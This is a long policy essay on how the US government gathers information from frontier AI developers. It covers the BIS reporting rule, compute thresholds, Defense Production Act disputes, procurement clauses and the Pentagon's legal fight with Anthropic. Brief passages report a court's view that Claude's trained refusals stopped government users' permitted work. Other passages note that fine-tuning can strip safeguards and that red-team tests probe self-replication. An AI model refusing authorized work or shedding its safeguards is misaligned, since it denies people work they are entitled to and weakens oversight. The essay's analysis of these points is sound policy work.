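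The order asked model developers about three things:

- their training activities, planned or under way, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response

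The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they had on four dangers: helping non-state actors develop biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replicating.

Section 4.2(a) of the order required developers to report test results, but it did not require them to run any tests. A developer that had never checked its model for biological risks could truthfully report that it had no results. The legal penalty applied only to withholding an answer. The requirement could still create some pressure to test, since few companies would want the embarrassment of telling the government that they hadn't checked.

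Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A company can't test what a model can do before training it, so Section 4.2(b) required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the secretary set them, the order imposed a temporary threshold based on the amount of computation used in training.

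Two further paragraphs told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to check the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. These rules relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead of the DPA. The department published a proposal in January 2024 but did not complete it before Biden left office.

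### The survey of January 2024

The job of collecting developers' reports went to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls and surveys defense-related industry. BIS began with a mandatory survey in January 2024 because that was quicker than writing a regulation. By September, the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers and Cloud Computing*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

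The public knows little more than that, since the department published neither a list of respondents nor a summary of their replies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the permanent rule, refers to the survey as a pilot. The answers therefore probably helped officials design the rule, and no other use is apparent from the announcement. It does not say that the survey led to a test, an investigation or a restriction on any model.

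Confidentiality only partly explains this silence. Section 705 protects what a company submits, such as its training plans or the security of its weights, but it would not have stopped BIS from saying how many companies it had written to, how many had replied, or whether any had refused. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether companies complied because they feared the penalty, wanted good relations with the government, or found the questions easy to answer.

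### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the permanent version on September 9, 2024, and published it two days later. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have added a standing reporting duty to the regulations on industrial surveys. The duty would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and people located in the United States. Anyone covered would have had to report training a model above the computing threshold, or acquiring or building a computing cluster above a separate threshold, if they were already doing so or planned to within six months.

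Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) summarizes the proposed thresholds, which differed from the temporary ones in Biden's order in two ways.

| | Biden's order, temporary threshold | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Training mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations | No separate threshold |
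| Speed of the cluster's internal network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's theoretical maximum speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | 10²⁰ operations per second |

An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros. The lack of a separate threshold for biological data was a real loss because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are usually much smaller than chatbots. Biden's order had set their threshold a thousand times lower for that reason.

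Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter, by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15. After BIS sent questions, a company would have had 30 calendar days to answer them, and seven more days to answer any request for clarification. A company that had reported once would have had to keep filing for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new to report. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists these confirmations among the rule's main duties.

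A company planning in September to begin a very large training run the following February would have had to notify BIS by October 15. If BIS sent its questions on October 20, the answers would be due on November 19, and any clarification by early December. Officials would know about the run roughly two months before it began. But if the company decided on October 16 to start training in November, its first notice would not be due until January 15, when the run would already be well under way. The rule gave officials no power to delay the run in either case.

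The questions would cover the same subjects as Biden's order: training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results. BIS added a broad category for other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. The rule listed these subjects but did not set specific questions, so BIS could change what it asked each quarter without a new regulation.

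BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that their reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, this is roughly 333 hours each, or two months of work for one employee. At that level, paperwork alone would hardly have slowed down a frontier developer. The range included zero even though BIS had already run a survey, probably because it had surveyed companies that might cross the thresholds, and few or none had yet done so.

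### Working out which models had to report

A developer can estimate the computation needed to train a model from two numbers, the model's parameters and the amount of training data. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the most common kind of language model, the estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterward takes about four more.

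| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Must report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 5% active at a time | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |

The model with 400 billion parameters closely resembles the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on a little over 15 trillion tokens and released in July 2024. It was among the most capable models whose weights anyone could download, yet training it took well under half the computation that would have triggered a report.

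The threshold for clusters was high too. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2024, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, so a cluster would have needed about 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁰. At its theoretical maximum speed, such a cluster could reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the maximum speed, so the same training would take about a month. A developer with a smaller cluster could still cross the model threshold by training for longer, and would then report the model but not the hardware.

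### What the threshold misses

The last row of the table shows one gap. The formula counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, and many developers now build models that use only a fraction of their parameters per token. DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, had 671 billion parameters but used about 37 billion per token. Its main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek would not have had to report a model of any size, because it is a foreign company and trained its model abroad.

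Training computation has also become a weaker indicator of what a model can do. On September 12, 2024, three days after BIS announced the rule, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Such a model performs better when it uses more computation on each answer, which the threshold did not count. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could therefore differ greatly in capability, depending on how long their users let them run.

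Modified models are harder to classify. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. But the reporting threshold applied to each training run, and a company that downloads another company's weights may need only a tiny run to add a dangerous skill or remove a safeguard. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. That developer would not have had to report the small model, even though the large one was reportable.

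The threshold would also have become less meaningful over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need a quarter of that in 2026 and no longer have to be reported. Developers of models with ordinary abilities, on the other hand, might reach the threshold because chips had become cheaper. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to keep updating the conditions, which could have corrected for this, but only if officials knew how fast methods were improving, which they might have learned from the reports.

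Despite these gaps, the threshold was a reasonable choice for its purpose. A company knows its training budget before it starts, and an auditor can check the figure afterward. The threshold determined only who had to answer questions, so reporting a harmless model would have taken its developer some staff time. Capability tests are better evidence of danger, but they work only once a model exists. For example, officials cannot say whether an untrained model will be covered under the June 2026 order's cyber threshold. An early-warning system would probably need both, using computation to decide who files a notice of training and tests to decide which finished models deserve a closer look.

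The lack of a lower threshold for biological models would have been the easiest gap to close, since Biden's order had already set one. Covering foreign developers would have been the hardest, because section 705 is useful only against companies that American courts have jurisdiction over.

### Whether a production law can reach AI safety tests

Free-market groups, including the Mercatus Center and the National Taxpayers Union, objected that the DPA is a law about production. Congress passed it so that the armed forces could get steel, engines and ammunition in time. In 2023 the government faced no shortage of chatbots and did not ask developers to make more. The groups argued that the information power exists to help officials run the Act's contract and supply programs, and that Biden used it to supervise a new industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate.

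The red-team results are the best evidence for the objection. They concern how dangerous a product is, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon, and a procurement officer could learn little from them about how many models American companies can supply. The quarterly schedule also supports the objection, because a study normally ends, while the reports to BIS would have continued for as long as a company kept training large models.

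Defenders of the requirement start with BIS's long practice of surveying industries that matter to defense, which BIS also relied on when it announced the rule. BIS still conducts these surveys. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organizations to find out what holds back 3D printing in defense production, according to Newsroom America. The 2003 amendment to section 705 expressly authorizes such studies, even when there is no shortage.

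In the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security also tied its questions to production. Military manufacturers already used AI to improve weapons, signals intelligence and cyber defenses. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build the most capable models, to decide whether to stimulate development of such models. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use, since the military could not depend on models that an enemy could steal or sabotage.

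The Act's definition of national defense supports this argument. The definition, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covers homeland security and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration" as well as military production. Congress added the infrastructure wording in the same 2003 law that added the sentence on industry studies. A government lawyer could therefore argue that questions about a model's ability to attack power grids or hospitals serve a purpose Congress wrote into the Act.

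Critics reply that a definition this loose can justify almost anything. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have used "an ever-expanding definition of national defense" to subsidize favored industries. Recent examples include $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Trump had formally determined that natural gas capacity was essential to national defense. Under Biden, members of Congress objected to using the Act for clean energy.

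The energy projects show that presidents can stretch the Act, but not that the AI reports were unlawful. The projects rest on Title III and on a $1 billion fund that Congress provided in 2025, whereas the reports rested on section 705 and cost the Treasury little. If anything, the projects weaken the complaint that Biden's reading was unusual, because studying the companies that supply AI to the military is no stranger a use of the Act than calling a gas pipeline essential to national defense.

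On balance, the defenders have the stronger legal case for most of the questions. Questions about how much computing power companies have, what they plan to train and how they protect their models fit well within a study of industrial capability. The red-team questions fit less well, although a buyer also wants to know how a product fails. BIS would have had the most trouble defending its final category, because "risks that present concerns" to national security could cover subjects with no connection to supply. A judge could reject those questions and leave the others in place. The discretion that section 705 gives the president would also help the government.

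Congress shows some sign of accepting a broad power to collect information. In April 2026, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 to send the full House H.R. 7688, a bill that would revise the whole Act. The bill would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but it would raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. It would bar the president from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, but the Congressional Research Service describes no change that would stop him from surveying AI developers. The bill would also set up a subcommittee to study emerging technologies, including AI. A committee vote is weak evidence of what Congress as a whole thinks, and nothing suggests that the members were voting on Biden's survey, though they had an obvious opportunity to forbid another one.

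### Revocation and the Act's expiry dates

BIS took comments on its proposal until October 11, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order three months later. Developers therefore had no continuing duty to report to BIS after the revocation, and Trump's June 2026 order did not create a new one.

A later president could revive the reports with little preparation by ordering a new survey of AI developers and having BIS reuse the questions from 2024. The permanent rule would take longer because the industry would have changed so much that BIS would probably have to reopen the proposal for comment.

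Such a president would also need the Act to be in force. Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it, and since 2025 Congress has renewed it only for months at a time.

| Expiry date | Law that set it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Defense act of August 2018 | The Act lapsed until November |
| January 30, 2026 | Spending law of November 2025 | Congress extended the Act in December |
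| September 30, 2026 | Defense act of December 2025 | Congress extended the Act in early September |
| December 11, 2026 | Stopgap spending law of September 2026 | In force on December 5 |

The lapse in autumn 2025 was the first since 1991. The November law that ended it moved the expiry date to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). During the lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could not sign new contracts with priority ratings, which put a government order ahead of a supplier's other work. They could arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already had a rating.

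In September 2026, Congress extended the Defense Production Act with one line in a long spending law. Section 2004 replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026". The Senate passed the law 90–6 and the House 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it on September 2, before the old deadline, so the Act did not lapse a second time.

It is unclear whether section 705 would still apply after December 11. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists the provisions that survive an expiry, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 lets the president obtain information while the Act is in effect and "for a period of two years thereafter". The government could cite those words to keep collecting reports. A company could respond that the words expired with the rest of the section, or that a power to gather information for administering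 the Act is of little use once almost none of the Act is left to administer.

That uncertainty would matter for a permanent reporting system. If BIS's rule had been in force in 2025, the October 15 notices would have come due during the lapse, and a developer would have had a respectable legal argument for skipping one. Section 706 would still have allowed prosecution for violations committed before the lapse.

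The provision on voluntary agreements among companies would stay in force even if other parts of the Act expired, so a president could still approve such agreements while the power to compel reports was in doubt.

H.R. 7688 would end the run of short extensions by renewing the Act until September 30, 2031. By mid-August 2026, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Another short extension is more likely, given that Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950. But a president who based a quarterly reporting requirement on the Act would have to plan for the chance that Congress again fails to renew it on time.

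## Enforcement through government contracts

A president who can't rely on the Defense Production Act can still use the government's purchasing power. Federal agencies decide what they buy and on what terms, so the president can tell them to put a condition in their AI contracts without a new law from Congress.

### How the "woke AI" order became a contract clause

Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Developers were bound by these principles only after officials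 turned them into contract terms.

| Step | Who acted | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14319, July 2025 | Trump | The two principles, and an instruction to put them in contracts |
| Memo on unbiased AI principles, December 2025 | OMB | The documents agencies must request, and a March 2026 deadline for updating their purchasing rules |
| Acquisition letter, 2026 | Department of Energy | An instruction to contracting officers to insert a specific clause |
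| Signed contract | Contracting officer and vendor | A duty the government can enforce |

OMB issued its memo on December 11, 2025, three weeks late. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, reports in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the Department of Energy's letter makes compliance "material" to a vendor's eligibility for award and payment. The letter also warns that a vendor that doesn't comply may lose the contract.

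A contracting officer would struggle to decide whether a model's answer about immigration is neutral. Trump's order partly avoids this problem by letting vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or evaluation results. OMB's memo requires agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Much of the clause therefore works as a contractual reporting requirement. It probably changes little at the largest developers, which already publish most of these documents.

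An agency that finds a breach can withhold payment or end the contract. The government can end most of its contracts for its own convenience, but it then has to pay for work done and some of the costs of winding up. Under Order 14319, contracts must instead make the vendor pay to remove the model if the agency terminates because the vendor broke the "woke AI" terms and didn't fix the problem within a reasonable period. A termination for default also goes on the company's record, which officials consider when the company bids again.

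The word "material" matters because of the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. Suppose a vendor collects $10 million for a chatbot after certifying that it disclosed every system prompt, but hid one that steers the chatbot's political answers. If a court found that the government had lost the whole $10 million, the vendor would owe three times that amount, plus a penalty for each false invoice. Employees who know about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

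The Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that calling a contract term material is relevant but not decisive, and that an agency weakens its case if it keeps paying after it learns of the breach. A false statement about a hidden prompt would be much easier to prove than a false claim of neutrality.

### How a clause reaches a developer with no federal contract

Many agencies use AI models inside products they buy from companies other than the model's developer. For example, an agency might hire a contractor to build a system that answers questions about benefits. The contractor gets its model through a cloud platform, which licenses it from the developer. Only the contractor has signed a contract with the agency.

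The Department of Energy's clause requires contractors to pass its terms down to subcontractors at every level. Tillipman argues that even without such a requirement, the main contractor has a strong reason to demand the same commitments from its suppliers, because it certifies compliance and could face a False Claims Act suit if a supplier's failure makes the certification false. The contractor may ask an AI developer for incident reports, cooperation with audits, or limits on training with government data. If the developer refuses, the contractor has to find another model.

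These terms apply only to work for the government, so a developer can try to confine them to a government version of its product. Writing a separate usage policy or system prompt costs little, but training a separate model is expensive, so a contract term about training is more likely to affect the model that everyone else uses.

### Three ways to impose a condition

Tillipman describes three ways the government could make the voluntary review framework of June 2026 a condition of doing federal business. One is for Congress to write the condition into a purchasing statute, as it did for accessibility in Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires agencies to buy technology that disabled people can use. Vendors had to document that their products qualified, other large buyers began asking for the same documents, and many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than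 two versions.

The president and OMB could also act without Congress, as they did on "woke AI", through orders, memos and changes to the government's purchasing regulations. The last pathway is informal and the hardest to detect, and it would involve no government-wide rule to challenge. An agency can mention participation in the review framework in a single request for bids, or a contracting officer can consider it when deciding whether a company is responsible enough to receive a contract.

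Tillipman also distinguishes between a minimum condition, which prevents a developer that hasn't joined the framework from winning the contract, and a scoring advantage, which lets it bid at a disadvantage. If an agency awarded 10 points out of 100 for participation, a nonparticipant would need to score 10 points higher on everything else to tie a rival that had joined. When the leading models are close in quality, few bidders could make up that difference. A scoring advantage can therefore change developers' behavior almost as much as a minimum condition, and an agency can more easily defend it as a judgment about quality.

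### Whether preferences become requirements

Tillipman warns that what gives a bidder a scoring advantage now can later become a minimum condition. Her two main examples are the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which approves cloud services for government use, and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks the security of defense contractors.

FedRAMP began with a December 2011 OMB memo that required agencies to use the program. Agencies were slow to comply, and GAO found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use it. FedRAMP still became, in practice, a condition of selling cloud services to agencies, and it entered federal law in December 2022. Using the program was a duty from the start, weakly enforced at first and strengthened over eleven years.

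CMMC has a similar history, which Tillipman traces to a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information. By the end of 2017, defense contractors that held such information had to meet 110 security requirements. Many didn't, and in 2019 the Pentagon announced CMMC, which added inspections to check whether they did. Industry objections helped reduce the program from five levels to three and delayed it for years. The Pentagon began putting it into contracts in November 2025.

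The examples therefore support only the narrower claim that the executive branch can create a security standard on its own and, within ten or fifteen years, make it a condition of sale. Both examples are also successes, and other standards have gone from mandatory to optional. In 2022 OMB required software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide whether to ask for attestations. The June 2026 framework could become mandatory as Tillipman expects, particularly because agencies can't easily test advanced models themselves and will want to rely on someone else's assessment. But a later president could abandon it before it reaches most contracts.

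### What the procurement statute allows

Presidents usually base contract conditions on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 (FPASA), which lets them set policies they consider necessary for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let President Jimmy Carter require large contractors to follow his wage and price guidelines because it found a close enough connection between restraining inflation and saving the government money. A president can claim a similar connection for almost any rule, so later judges have had to decide how far the power extends.

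In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order barring federal agencies from buying from companies that permanently replaced striking workers. Clinton had argued that such companies were less reliable suppliers. The court held that he could not use government purchasing to take away employers' right under federal labor law to hire permanent replacements.

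The COVID-19 cases tested a contract condition that did not conflict with any such right. In September 2021, Biden ordered agencies to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated, reasoning that fewer sick workers would mean fewer delays. Federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. Appeals courts in the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled against him, mainly because they read the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act (FPASA) as a law about how the government buys things and thought a public health measure of that size needed clearer authority. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in April 2023. Biden ended it the next month, the Ninth Circuit later withdrew its decision as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the question. Appeals courts have since also split over Biden's minimum wage for contractors.

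Order 14319 would probably survive a challenge under these cases because it concerns the quality of the product the agency is buying. A requirement that every AI vendor submit all its models for government review, including models it sells only to the public, would be harder to defend because it would reach beyond the purchase, as the vaccine mandate did. *Reich* would also become a serious obstacle if Congress passed a law that let developers release models without approval.

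The Constitution also limits enforcement through contracts. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment protects government contractors from losing work in retaliation for their speech. That protection became central in 2026, when the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic accept a contract term.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

The largest dispute over AI contract terms concerned restrictions a developer had placed on the government. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic underwent 18 months of vetting for top secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed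 offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could choose a target and fire without human direction.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a term permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

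Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions, and that AI allows surveillance on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having a say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call, even if one were rarely needed.

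Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

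### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

The day after the meeting, Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that Hegseth probably meant Title I of the Act. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded.

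If Hegseth had demanded only that Anthropic drop its contractual restrictions, the government could have argued that it wanted the same product on different terms. Title I lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could have replied that it didn't sell unrestricted Claude to anyone, so the government was demanding a new product. Commerce Department regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein thought neither side was certain to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

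An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and Anthropic could have argued that its training choices are a form of speech. Rozenshtein compared such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. One judge refused, but the FBI had relied on a weaker statute than the Defense Production Act.

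Critics saw a contradiction between Hegseth's two threats, since one implied that Claude was essential to national defense and the other that it was a danger. The two positions are not completely incompatible, because a buyer can need a product and distrust its maker. But an official who truly feared sabotage would have little reason to force a company he suspected to keep supplying him.

### The designation and the ban

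Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

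Neither post was an executive order, but agencies obeyed them far more quickly than earlier orders to list their AI uses. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management began cutting off access to Anthropic's products that same Friday. The Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use of them. A State Department official told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible.

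Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Negotiations were still under way on the morning of March 4, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the prohibition to defense contracts.

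Hegseth's ban on contractors was the stronger threat because most of the revenue Anthropic stood to lose came from other customers. Its own Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that reinstating all the measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The government offered no evidence to rebut that estimate.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

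Hegseth had relied on two similar statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Broadest description of the act | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
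| Early ruling | Blocked the measures, March 26 | Left the exclusion in force, April 8 |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier, but she ruled that Trump and Hegseth had gone much further and punished Anthropic for criticizing the government. The Pentagon's entire written justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after the posts. He listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons. Lin also found that section 3252 did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

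Government lawyers had changed their account of the danger. Michael first declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use. Lin also noted that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

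Lin rejected Anthropic's argument that Trump had no authority to tell agencies to stop using its products, because the company hadn't shown that he had clearly exceeded whatever background constitutional authority a president has. Trump's instruction failed because it was retaliatory and Anthropic didn't get a fair process. A president who dropped a supplier quietly and for a documented reason would be much harder to beat in court.

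The Pentagon's strongest argument appears in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks and wrote that this had stopped government users' work more than once. In one incident, described in the California case, a commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem. A second dispute was over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Katsas thought the episode had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

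Katsas wrote that the officials "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The argument holds even if Anthropic has no secret switch, because testing before installation might miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual battlefield situation. Ending Anthropic's own contract wouldn't have removed the risk, because other contractors had built Claude into products they supplied to the military.

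The two courts also disagreed about speech. In a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces, Katsas relied on the timeline. Anthropic had argued publicly for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept expanding the relationship and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The timeline is good evidence that the refusal started the dispute, but it explains less well why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract. On that question, Michael's complaint about the press favors Anthropic.

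Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that section 4713 didn't authorize the exclusion, so she did not address the speech question. The statute's wording gives each side a serious argument. Section 4713 uses "any person" where the older statute uses "an adversary", and a loyal American company is a person. But the acts it lists, such as sabotage and "maliciously" adding unwanted functions, involve bad faith, and judges often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the examples before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law pointed to different threats.

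### Where the dispute stands

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported the company's argument that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

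Together, the two decisions let the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but not from defense contractors' unrelated commercial work. Other agencies may still choose a different supplier for ordinary reasons, but Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to an injunction stopping them from carrying out Trump's ban.

Contractors may avoid Anthropic anyway. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company that uses Claude in both military and civilian work may find it simpler to drop the model than to prove it has kept the two uses separate. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic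 Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain.

Despite the pressure, Anthropic did not give up its two restrictions before the deadline. Rozenshtein wrote that by late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. They did so before the designation, so the ban can't explain their decision, but the wish to keep a large customer may be enough to explain it.

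In June 2026, while both cases were pending, Trump issued a broader instruction in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Tillipman reports that it directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. It also covers companies that serve those agencies only as subcontractors.

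## Voluntary review of models before release

Developers also give the government information that no statute or contract requires. Since 2024, some have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Trump's Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second kind of review, led by national security agencies.

### Testing agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five.

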